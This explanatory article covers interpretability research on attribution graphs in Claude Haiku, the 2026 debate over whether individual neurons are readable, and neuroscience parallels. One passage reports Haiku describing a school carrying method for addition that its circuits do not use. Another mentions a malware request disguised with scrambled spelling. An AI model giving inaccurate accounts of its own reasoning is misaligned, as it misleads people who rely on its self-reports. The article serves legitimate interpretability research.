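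total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same contributions. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is large, so at least one total on the right must be large enough to activate it too. But neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 makes 5. The model needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs, and then a later feature can collect all the pairs with the same sum.

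When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed but the features for the size of the answer stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. This explanation is uncertain. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

The same lookup-table feature was also active just before the year in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where nobody had asked for a sum. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than another sum would be, because it shows the model using the feature for the same calculation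 in a very different text.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph did not show this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do arithmetic.

The researchers had also misread the feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5 when they relied only on examples of ordinary text. They could correct this because they had the full set of sums to check it against. No such set exists for features about, say, refusing a request, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

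### What the graphs leave out

The examples above are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Models at the time could already write thousands of words of reasoning before answering.

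Fixing the attention patterns leaves a major gap, because the graphs then show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. A graph of the circuit for names in GPT-2 small would also omit the most interesting part, since most of that circuit determines which name to attend to.

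The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Further interventions showed that three features for correct answers were crucial, but the team had to find them separately.

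Error terms can hide a computation. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but the part of the graph covering the scrambled words was almost entirely error terms, so they couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. Such text was rare in the transcoder's training data, so the graph failed on the kind of unusual input that people might most want to understand.

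The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default when someone asks about a person. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppresses these features, so they are missing from the graph for a question about him. The researchers found them by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they artificially suppressed the features in a question about Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

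Each graph covers one prompt, and it is hard to know how far the same circuit applies to other prompts. Lindsey's team asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three graphs. The mechanism was still largely shared. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of the prompt it was answering.

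A more general method would be to study the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But a model with millions of overlapping features also has large weights between features that are never active together, and those weights don't affect what the model does. Counting pairs more heavily when they are often active together made the important connections clearer, but it also hid cases where one feature keeps another switched off, because the two are seldom active together. Ameisen and colleagues got a clear general picture only for the addition of small numbers.

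The replacement model may also reach the same result as Claude by a different method. To measure this, the team made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for short steps than for long chains. On this evidence, the diagram of the Dallas circuit is a good summary of the main steps, but the connections in the full graph are not all equally reliable.

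### Open tools and other ways to find circuits

Only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku, because it doesn't publish Claude's weights. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs on models whose weights are available. On the website Neuronpedia, people can explore and label the graphs, and change features to test their ideas. The developers had already used the tools to study how Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B handle multi-step reasoning and multiple languages. Both models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, but other researchers can check the results.

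In June 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. A known mechanism is useful for testing circuit tracing because researchers can compare the graph with it, whereas with Haiku they could check the graph only through interventions.

Other researchers have tried to make the network itself easier to trace. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried weight-sparse training on small transformers. Most of the weights in a model trained this way are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Suppose a model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In an ordinary network, thousands of small weights might contribute to the choice. If only a handful of connections lead from the opening mark to the prediction, a person can follow them one by one, without a transcoder or error terms. The resulting circuit may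 suggest how an ordinary model does the same task, but researchers would have to test that, because the circuit belongs to the specially trained model.

Parameter decomposition starts with an ordinary trained model and divides up its weights instead of its activations. The aim is to write a table of weights *W* as a sum of simpler tables:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + …

Researchers look for parts of the model that can be removed with little effect on the output, except for the few that a given input needs. For example, the Dallas prompt should not need a part that handles French grammar. These parts stay the same across prompts, unlike an attribution graph, which applies to only one. They can include the weights that determine where attention goes.

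Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. Splitting a model's weights into parts that add up to the original avoids the need for a replacement model, but the same weights can be split in countless ways. As with an autoencoder's features, researchers have to show that a particular split reflects how the model works, and then find out what each part does.

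## The 2026 case for going back to single neurons

A network has only one set of neurons, so researchers who study them don't have to choose among countless ways to split up the model. They had turned to other units because most neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misjudged the neurons.

Cammarata helped create the view he argues against in the essay. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He now works at Goodfire, which published the essay, and he describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis. His main claim is that people can study a network through its neurons and the connections between them, without first training a second network to untangle it.

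### The cat-and-car neuron again

InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, had been the standard example of a polysemantic neuron since 2020. Cammarata had looked at its grid of images hundreds of times. In a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, he recalls that he had never spent even a few seconds wondering what single thing the images might all show. When he did, he saw almost at once that they shared a V shape.

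A description like this is of little use if it fits only the images that suggested it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a pool table activates it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. The dobermann and the pool table are the most useful of these examples, because a detector for animal faces should respond to the dog, and a detector for cats and cars has no reason to respond to the table.

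Olah and colleagues had rejected the idea of a shared look because they saw no common shape in the feature visualisations, but they could have missed one.

These examples are still weaker evidence than researchers had for the curve detectors, which they tested with artificial curves at many orientations and then rebuilt by hand. A similar test for this neuron would use plain V shapes, without animals or vehicles, and vary the angle until the neuron stopped responding. The description would also have to account for the cat legs that activated the neuron in 2020.

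The same mistake may have affected other neurons. Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose, regardless of the object. A dog and a car facing the same way could activate the same neuron. Anyone who names the objects in the pictures will call such a neuron a mixture, so he suggests trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

### Retraining InceptionV1

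Most neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had looked like arbitrary mixtures, and researchers could easily interpret almost none of them. Superposition had seemed to explain this. Cammarata instead attributes it to faults in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made the neurons look even less coherent.

To test this, he trained the model again with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the model size and the training data the same. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

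If the network had mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons for the contents of ImageNet, the new version should have mixed them too, so the experiment is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't the main cause in this model. But that evidence depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that newer vision networks were no easier for ordinary viewers to interpret than the original InceptionV1. They sampled units from whole networks of quite different designs, so their result doesn't contradict his, but it suggests that newer architectures don't automatically have neurons that are easier to interpret.

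He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If small networks depended on superposition, they should have combined more unrelated things in each neuron. He found that their neurons covered broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has several, each for a particular kind. Bricken's team had seen autoencoder features split in a similar way when they lengthened the list of features.

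The essay also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 had a clear car detector. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought that the network was storing the feature across these neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

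This removes the best-known example of superposition in a vision model, but it doesn't rule out superposition in the toy networks, where the output does recover the features. It also doesn't explain away Bricken's Arabic feature, which was spread over 27 neurons and affected the model's predictions.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Some neurons do respond to things with no shared shape or subject. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing learns to detect something closely related, then something related to that. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated.

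Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, largely regardless of what they are, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because they are related, if only through an intermediate step. You may not be able to tell which happened by looking at a trained neuron, but you can by watching it during training. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy later layers, and followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find. He reports that they took on meanings related to those they already had, rather than new ones at random. He had suggested the idea in a 2021 paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, but had not then watched neurons develop.

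A neuron can also look arbitrary because the person examining it lacks information. *I Can See Everything* quotes his account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses containing base64 strings and to some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded base64 contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also fitted once he had it translated. A human rater who couldn't read either would have called the neuron polysemantic.

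Other neurons have a single meaning that takes a whole sentence to express. One example in the essay is a neuron for the righteousness someone feels when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata says neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common his team has found. In 2023, OpenAI had suspected that some of its low scores came from concepts people have no word for.

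### Counting a neuron's jobs

For modern language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles. Many of these models use a type of neuron called SwiGLU, which computes two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate total *g* and the up total *u*, and multiplies them after applying an activation function to the first:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU, like GeLU, is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If *g* is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76. The neuron's activation is then about 5.3 when *u* is 3 and about −5.3 when *u* is −3. If *g* is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation stays close to zero for both values of *u*.

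A neuron's positive activation pushes the residual stream in one direction, and a negative one pushes it in the opposite direction. These two signs, or poles, can occur in quite different texts and have separate meanings. GPT-2's neurons mostly have only a positive pole, because GeLU never goes below about −0.17.

Cammarata estimates, from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

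These shares depend on where Cammarata sets the cutoff for weak activations. One neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines of the period. It has one meaning if only strong activations count, but including the weak ones gives it one main meaning with related ones, or perhaps several meanings. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related meanings rather than making a neuron unreadable. In small samples he studied more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. That is an easier standard, because a neuron with four related meanings also passes it.

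His tools also made mistakes. They sometimes labelled the *Titanic* neuron as doing an unrelated job when it was predicting that the next word would be "boat", because they used only the text before each activation. When Cammarata examined such "unrelated jobs" in depth, he almost always found an explanation of this kind. He included an overall figure because early readers of the essay wanted one, but he warns against treating it as precise.

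### Why 90 per cent doesn't replace 1.7 per cent

The essay contrasts these results with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata has since examined 500 randomly chosen neurons in the same model with modern AI tools. He estimates that about 70 per cent of them have one main meaning.

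| Audit | What it covered | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's label predicted the activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The 2023 test measured how well a short label predicted a neuron's activation on each token. The newer audits check whether those activations belong together, which is an easier standard to meet. Suppose a neuron has activations of 5 on "Titanic", 4 on the name of another ship, 3 on "steam engine" and 0 on two unrelated words. If GPT-4 labels it "the Titanic" and predicts activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the correlation is about 0.63. A cut-off of 0.8 would reject the label, but someone counting the neuron's jobs could still reasonably say that it has one main job with related offshoots.

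Both audits were of GPT-2 XL, so a change in the model can't explain the increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent. Better tools probably account for some of it and the easier standard for the rest, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The small sample matters less, because with 500 random neurons, chance would usually shift the estimate by no more than about four percentage points.

The unit of counting also changed, from neurons in GPT-2 XL to poles in Qwen3-32B. A neuron with a positive pole for legal terms and a negative pole for birds would count as two clean poles, each with one job, although many people would call the whole neuron polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would be clean in only 81 per cent of neurons. The figures therefore can't show how much more readable Qwen3-32B is than GPT-2 XL. *I Can See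 Everything*, which otherwise praises the work, also rejects a direct comparison between 1.7 and 90 per cent.

### How loose is "one main job"?

An OpenAI employee wrote that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were more reserved. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

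An inventive reader can find something in common between almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated until you learn that they all come from Italy. The essay uses the example to show that a hidden theme can connect seemingly unrelated things, but a reader who noticed the theme only after seeing the list could just as easily have invented one. A real theme should also predict new cases, so the neuron should respond to other Italian exports but not to sports cars or kiwifruit from elsewhere.

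Cammarata partly anticipates Nanda's objection in the essay. He agrees that the percentages depend on what you count as one thing, but doesn't think that question matters much for interpretability. He cares more about why a neuron's meanings are grouped together. He would think of a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats those meanings as similar.

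This is a good answer to the claim that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, but it helps less with explaining a particular output. If one neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", you still have to work out which of them activated it and what the rest of the network did as a result.

### Testing descriptions on new text

In November, Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The paper describes neurons as sparse, predictable units of computation that can be described concisely.

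Their method identifies the subcircuits that a neuron takes part in and groups similar ones into what they call modes, rather than judging whether the neuron's inputs look alike to a person. A neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several. One of their neurons is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. If the network uses the neuron differently in the two cases, that is a reason to separate them, whether or not a person thinks Colorado and tornadoes are related.

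AI agents write the descriptions, and Tigges and colleagues evaluate them in four ways:

- *detection*
- *classification of a neuron's modes*
- *simulation*, which means predicting its activations, as OpenAI did in 2023
- *synthesis of new inputs*

They also use random directions as a baseline for their analysis of modes. Such tests are a more direct answer to Nanda than another count of meanings, because a description too vague to be wrong is of little use for prediction.

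The paper's test of sparsity used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In this model, one shared expert is also active on every token. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, Tigges's team ranked the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts by activation strength, kept the strongest 320 in each layer and set the rest to zero. They left the shared expert untouched. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

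On each token, the model can do without about 92 per cent of the neurons in its chosen experts and still predict text nearly as well. That would make explaining a prediction much easier, because most neurons could be left out. But the inneratom-ai group points out that the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, rather than 8 per cent, when the shared expert is counted. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

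### Larger models use more neurons

The companion paper's sparsity figures come from this one model. The inneratom-ai group repeated the test on 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, including 17 dense ones, which use the same MLPs on every token. For each model, the group measured how many neurons it had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about 20 times as high. All four dense families showed the same pattern:

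| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. The falling share fits this, since a narrower neuron should matter on fewer tokens. For explaining a prediction, though, the number of neurons matters more than the share. A complete account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve about 286,000 neurons, even if each had a clear label. Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku averaged 235 active features per token. These are different models, and replacing the MLP layers with transcoder features caused far larger errors than this test allows. Still, the comparison shows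 why researchers might want features even if individual neurons are readable.

The test may also overstate how many neurons an explanation needs. It ranks neurons by how active they are rather than by their effect on the output. Its goal is also to preserve every prediction in ordinary text, and tracing a single behaviour should take fewer neurons. The inneratom-ai group credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model.

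The neurons in a mixture-of-experts model look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But the group found this only when it measured an expert's neurons on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If an expert receives mostly recipes, for example, a neuron that responds to anything hot will seem to respond specifically to hot food. In two models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

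These results are preliminary. The group publishes under a pseudonym, this was its first post on the forum LessWrong, and it asked Goodfire's researchers to point out any mistakes. Despite the post's title, the experiment measures only how many neurons a model needs, not whether they are readable. The group plans a separate labelling study to check Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

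In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's answer, as well as what activates it. They did this work as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helped the model to say "John" in two unrelated prompts. One prompt was about software for cracking passwords, such as John the Ripper, and the other was about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by these inputs, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic, and an automatic description of when it activates didn't mention the name. Labels based on inputs, like those OpenAI's method produced, can therefore miss a simple function.

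Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is encouraging, but the figure would not count a neuron that contributed to one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

They also studied how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which fits with Huang and colleagues' finding that swapping one neuron's activation in GPT-2 never changed an answer. But the neurons they had to change generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons even if each is readable. Researchers had often treated the spread of concepts as a reason to stop studying neurons, but it may only be a reason to study more of them together.

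Another possibility is that superposition occurs in the model, but not in its neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models at or near full capacity store extra features in overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. Saving space matters much more in the stream, which is narrow relative to the number of neurons that write to it. If the neurons also used superposition, she expects that interference would cause too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She adds that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas superposition there might be expected to produce more.

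She gives reasons for her view but doesn't test it directly. Still, it would explain how both sides could have good evidence. Anthropic trained its autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, where they might still be useful even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

### Neurons in combination

Nanda's other objection would remain even if every neuron had a clear meaning. He worries that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, yet neither label would hint at the plan.

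Checking every combination of neurons isn't practical. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a computation can involve many more than two neurons. Most pairs probably have no important joint effect, but researchers would need a way to find the ones that do.

Cammarata says he no longer thinks of neurons mainly as object detectors. In a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he compares them to control flow, the part of a computer program that decides which instructions run next. He says that whether a neuron has a single meaning is "almost the wrong question", and that it is better to ask what the neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Answering that requires studying the neurons before and after it.

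He is optimistic that this will get easier. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which each part you work out limits what the neighbouring parts can be. It may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to find only the most important parts. If a neuron is labelled "socks" but the neurons it feeds all concern something else, the label is wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues' work on subcircuits is a step in this direction, since it includes two case studies of how a model distinguishes a neuron's different meanings.

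Such studies start from a neuron or a behaviour that researchers have already chosen to examine, but nobody has thought to look for the combination in Nanda's example, and it might be active only in rare situations. Cammarata suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this "highly speculative".

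## Brain mapping as a guide, and its limits

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to study single cells, groups of cells or whole regions of the brain. Interpretability researchers have followed a similar path. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers in both fields have to deal with neurons that respond to several things, and disagree about whether "grandmother neurons" exist. A grandmother neuron is a hypothetical cell that responds only to your grandmother.

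### Cells that respond to edges

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They placed a fine electrode next to a cell, projected shapes onto a screen and counted the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal. Spots of light had little effect. Then, as they inserted a glass slide into the projector, a cell began to fire rapidly. It was responding to the faint moving line cast by the edge of the glass, but only when the line was at a certain angle.

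In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel described two main types of cells in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a line at a particular angle in one place, while a complex cell responds to such a line anywhere in a larger area. They suggested that a simple cell adds up signals from cells that each respond to a small round spot, with the spots in a row. A complex cell could then combine signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle.

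The curve detectors in InceptionV1 work much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied, but Olah's team could read the connections from the weights, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to infer them from the cells' responses. Hubel and Wiesel's work gave a convincing account of an early step in vision, but it didn't explain how a cat gets from detecting edges to recognising a mouse. They could also only learn how cells responded to the shapes they thought to show.

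### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported cells that seemed to respond to particular people. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. They showed each patient about 90 pictures, noted which ones made a cell fire, and then showed several views of the people and objects in those pictures. One cell fired for every photograph of Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for other people, animals or buildings. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, so it could not have been responding to a shared shape.

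A cell that seems to stand for one person may also respond to many other things. Suppose a cell responds to half a per cent of the things a patient can recognise. If the patient can recognise 20,000 things, the cell responds to 100 of them. But in a test with 90 pictures, it would respond on average to fewer than one, so it would usually seem to respond to one thing or none. The group later estimated that such cells respond to between 50 and 150 things each. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

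Many of the patient's cells must respond to Jennifer Aniston. The electrodes reached only a tiny fraction of the cells in the area, so if only one cell responded to her, the researchers would almost certainly have missed it. They only recorded activity, so they couldn't tell what the cell they found contributed to the patient's memory or recognition of her.

### Populations of cells

In the 1980s, Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached in different directions. Each cell fired fastest for one direction and gradually more slowly for directions further away. In a simple version of their model, a cell that prefers direction *p* fires at

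rate = 20 + 10 cos(*θ* − *p*)

spikes per second when the monkey reaches in direction *θ*. For a reach at 30 degrees, a cell that prefers 0 degrees fires at 28.7. It would fire at the same rate for a reach at −30 degrees, so this cell alone can't tell you which way the arm is going. A cell that prefers 90 degrees settles the matter, because it fires at 25 for the first reach and 15 for the second.

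The researchers estimated the direction of a reach by adding together the preferred directions of many cells, each weighted by how far the cell's firing rate was from normal. The sum was close to the actual direction. This population code is more reliable than a single cell because errors in different cells partly cancel out. The result shows that a researcher can read the direction from these cells, but it doesn't prove that the monkey's brain uses them in the same way. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether such cells represent the direction of a movement or something related to it, such as muscle force.

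Other cells respond to combinations of factors. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and then use that memory in one of two tasks. Many cells had mixed selectivity, meaning their response to a picture depended on other things, such as the task. Such cells are hard to describe with a simple label.

But mixed cells can be useful. Suppose a monkey should press a button for red in task 1 and for green in task 2, but not for the other two combinations. If one cell signals "red" and another signals "task 1", no weighted sum of the two can separate the right combinations from the wrong ones. This is the same problem that Haiku solves with its lookup-table features for addition. Adding a cell for "red in task 1" solves it:

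output = 1 − red − task 1 + 2 × (red in task 1)

Each term is either 1 or 0, and the output is 1 exactly when the monkey should press. A cell can therefore have mixed responses because a later step needs the combination, even if the brain has cells to spare. Rigotti and colleagues also found less variety in these combined responses when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied on them. Superposition and Cammarata's recursive generalization are not the only possible reasons why a neuron is hard to label.

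### Areas of the brain

Doctors were linking parts of the brain to abilities long before anyone could record from single cells. In 1861, Paul Broca described a man who could say little except "tan" and had damage to his left frontal lobe. Brain scanners later let researchers look for such areas in healthy people. In 1997, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun used functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to compare responses to faces and everyday objects. In 12 of 15 people, they found a patch of the fusiform gyrus, now called the fusiform face area, that responded more to faces. They then tested houses, hands and scrambled faces to rule out simpler explanations.

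There is also causal evidence. Damage to this part of the brain can leave people unable to recognise faces, even when they can still recognise most objects. When Parvizi and colleagues electrically stimulated the area in a patient in 2012, he said that the face of the person in front of him had changed.

Knowing where the brain processes faces doesn't explain how it does so. Each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells or more. Even the label "face area" is open to dispute. Gauthier and colleagues found that the area responded more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts, and argued that it specialises in telling similar things apart.

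In 2017, Chang and Tsao recorded from about 200 cells in face areas of monkeys' brains and used the recordings to reconstruct the faces that the monkeys had seen. Each cell's response depended on how far a face lay along one direction in a space of possible faces. A cell could respond identically to two quite different faces if they differed only in directions at right angles to its own. Researchers had used the scans to decide where to put the electrodes, and the recordings then helped explain how the cells together could represent a particular face.

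### Looking for a language network

Scans and lesions can find areas with particular functions in a brain, so similar methods might find them in a language model. The human language network is a good test because researchers can locate it simply, by finding the areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. These areas respond much less to arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to them can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic or work out what somebody else believes.

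AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from this kind of brain experiment. They recorded the numbers in the residual stream after every transformer block and treated each one as a separate unit. For each unit, they calculated

*t* = (*m*ₛ − *m*ₙ) / √(*v*ₛ/240 + *v*ₙ/240)

where *m*ₛ and *m*ₙ are its average activations on sentences and non-words, and *v*ₛ and *v*ₙ are the variances. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.9 and both variances are 0.36, *t* is about 5.5. A high *t* means that the difference is large compared with the uncertainty in the averages. The researchers selected the units with the highest values. In a model with 32 blocks and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the top 1 per cent is about 1,300 units.

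The researchers then set the selected language units to zero. After "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B normally continues "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, it repeated the word "fool". With the same number of random units removed instead, it still completed the sentence as usual. Across ten models and three language tests, removing 0.125 per cent of the units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations when they were language units and by 0.1 when they were chosen at random.

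The units also behaved like the human network in other ways. They responded more to sentences than to scrambled sentences or sentences whose main words were replaced with made-up ones. They were more active on English than on equations or computer code. Small groups of language units also predicted brain activity in people reading the same text better than small groups of random units did.

The results for other abilities were much less consistent. Human brains also have a network for demanding tasks and another for thinking about what people believe. To find units in the models that might play similar roles, the researchers compared hard with easy arithmetic for demanding tasks, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs for beliefs. Removing the selected units had the expected effect on reasoning in only three of ten models, and on understanding beliefs in only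 four of ten.

EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the team works, compares the damaged models with stroke patients who lose their language while "everything else is intact". This comparison also has a serious gap, because a text-only model without language can't understand a question about arithmetic, so questions can't test whether its arithmetic is intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate language from other abilities in the models the way neuroscientists have in people.

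The "language units" should also be interpreted with caution because they are coordinates of the residual stream, and an equivalent model with rotated coordinates would have a different list of them. The experiment found coordinates that matter a great deal for language, which is a weaker result than finding a separate language system.

### The J-space and the global workspace

A more ambitious comparison is with how the brain handles information that a person can talk about. You can say what you plan to cook, but not how your visual system recognises the onions. Global workspace theory explains this difference by proposing that many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. The workspace holds only a small amount of information at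 a time.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has something similar. They studied which information the model can report and use flexibly, and took no position on whether the model experiences that information.

They looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Suppose you make a small change to the stream *h* in a middle layer. You can calculate the resulting change in the stream after the last layer, *h*_final, at the same position and all later ones. For small changes, a table of numbers called a Jacobian gives this effect. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

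*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

They could then read the stream in the middle layer by applying *J* and the model's usual final step, *W*:

word scores = *W* × norm(*Jh*)

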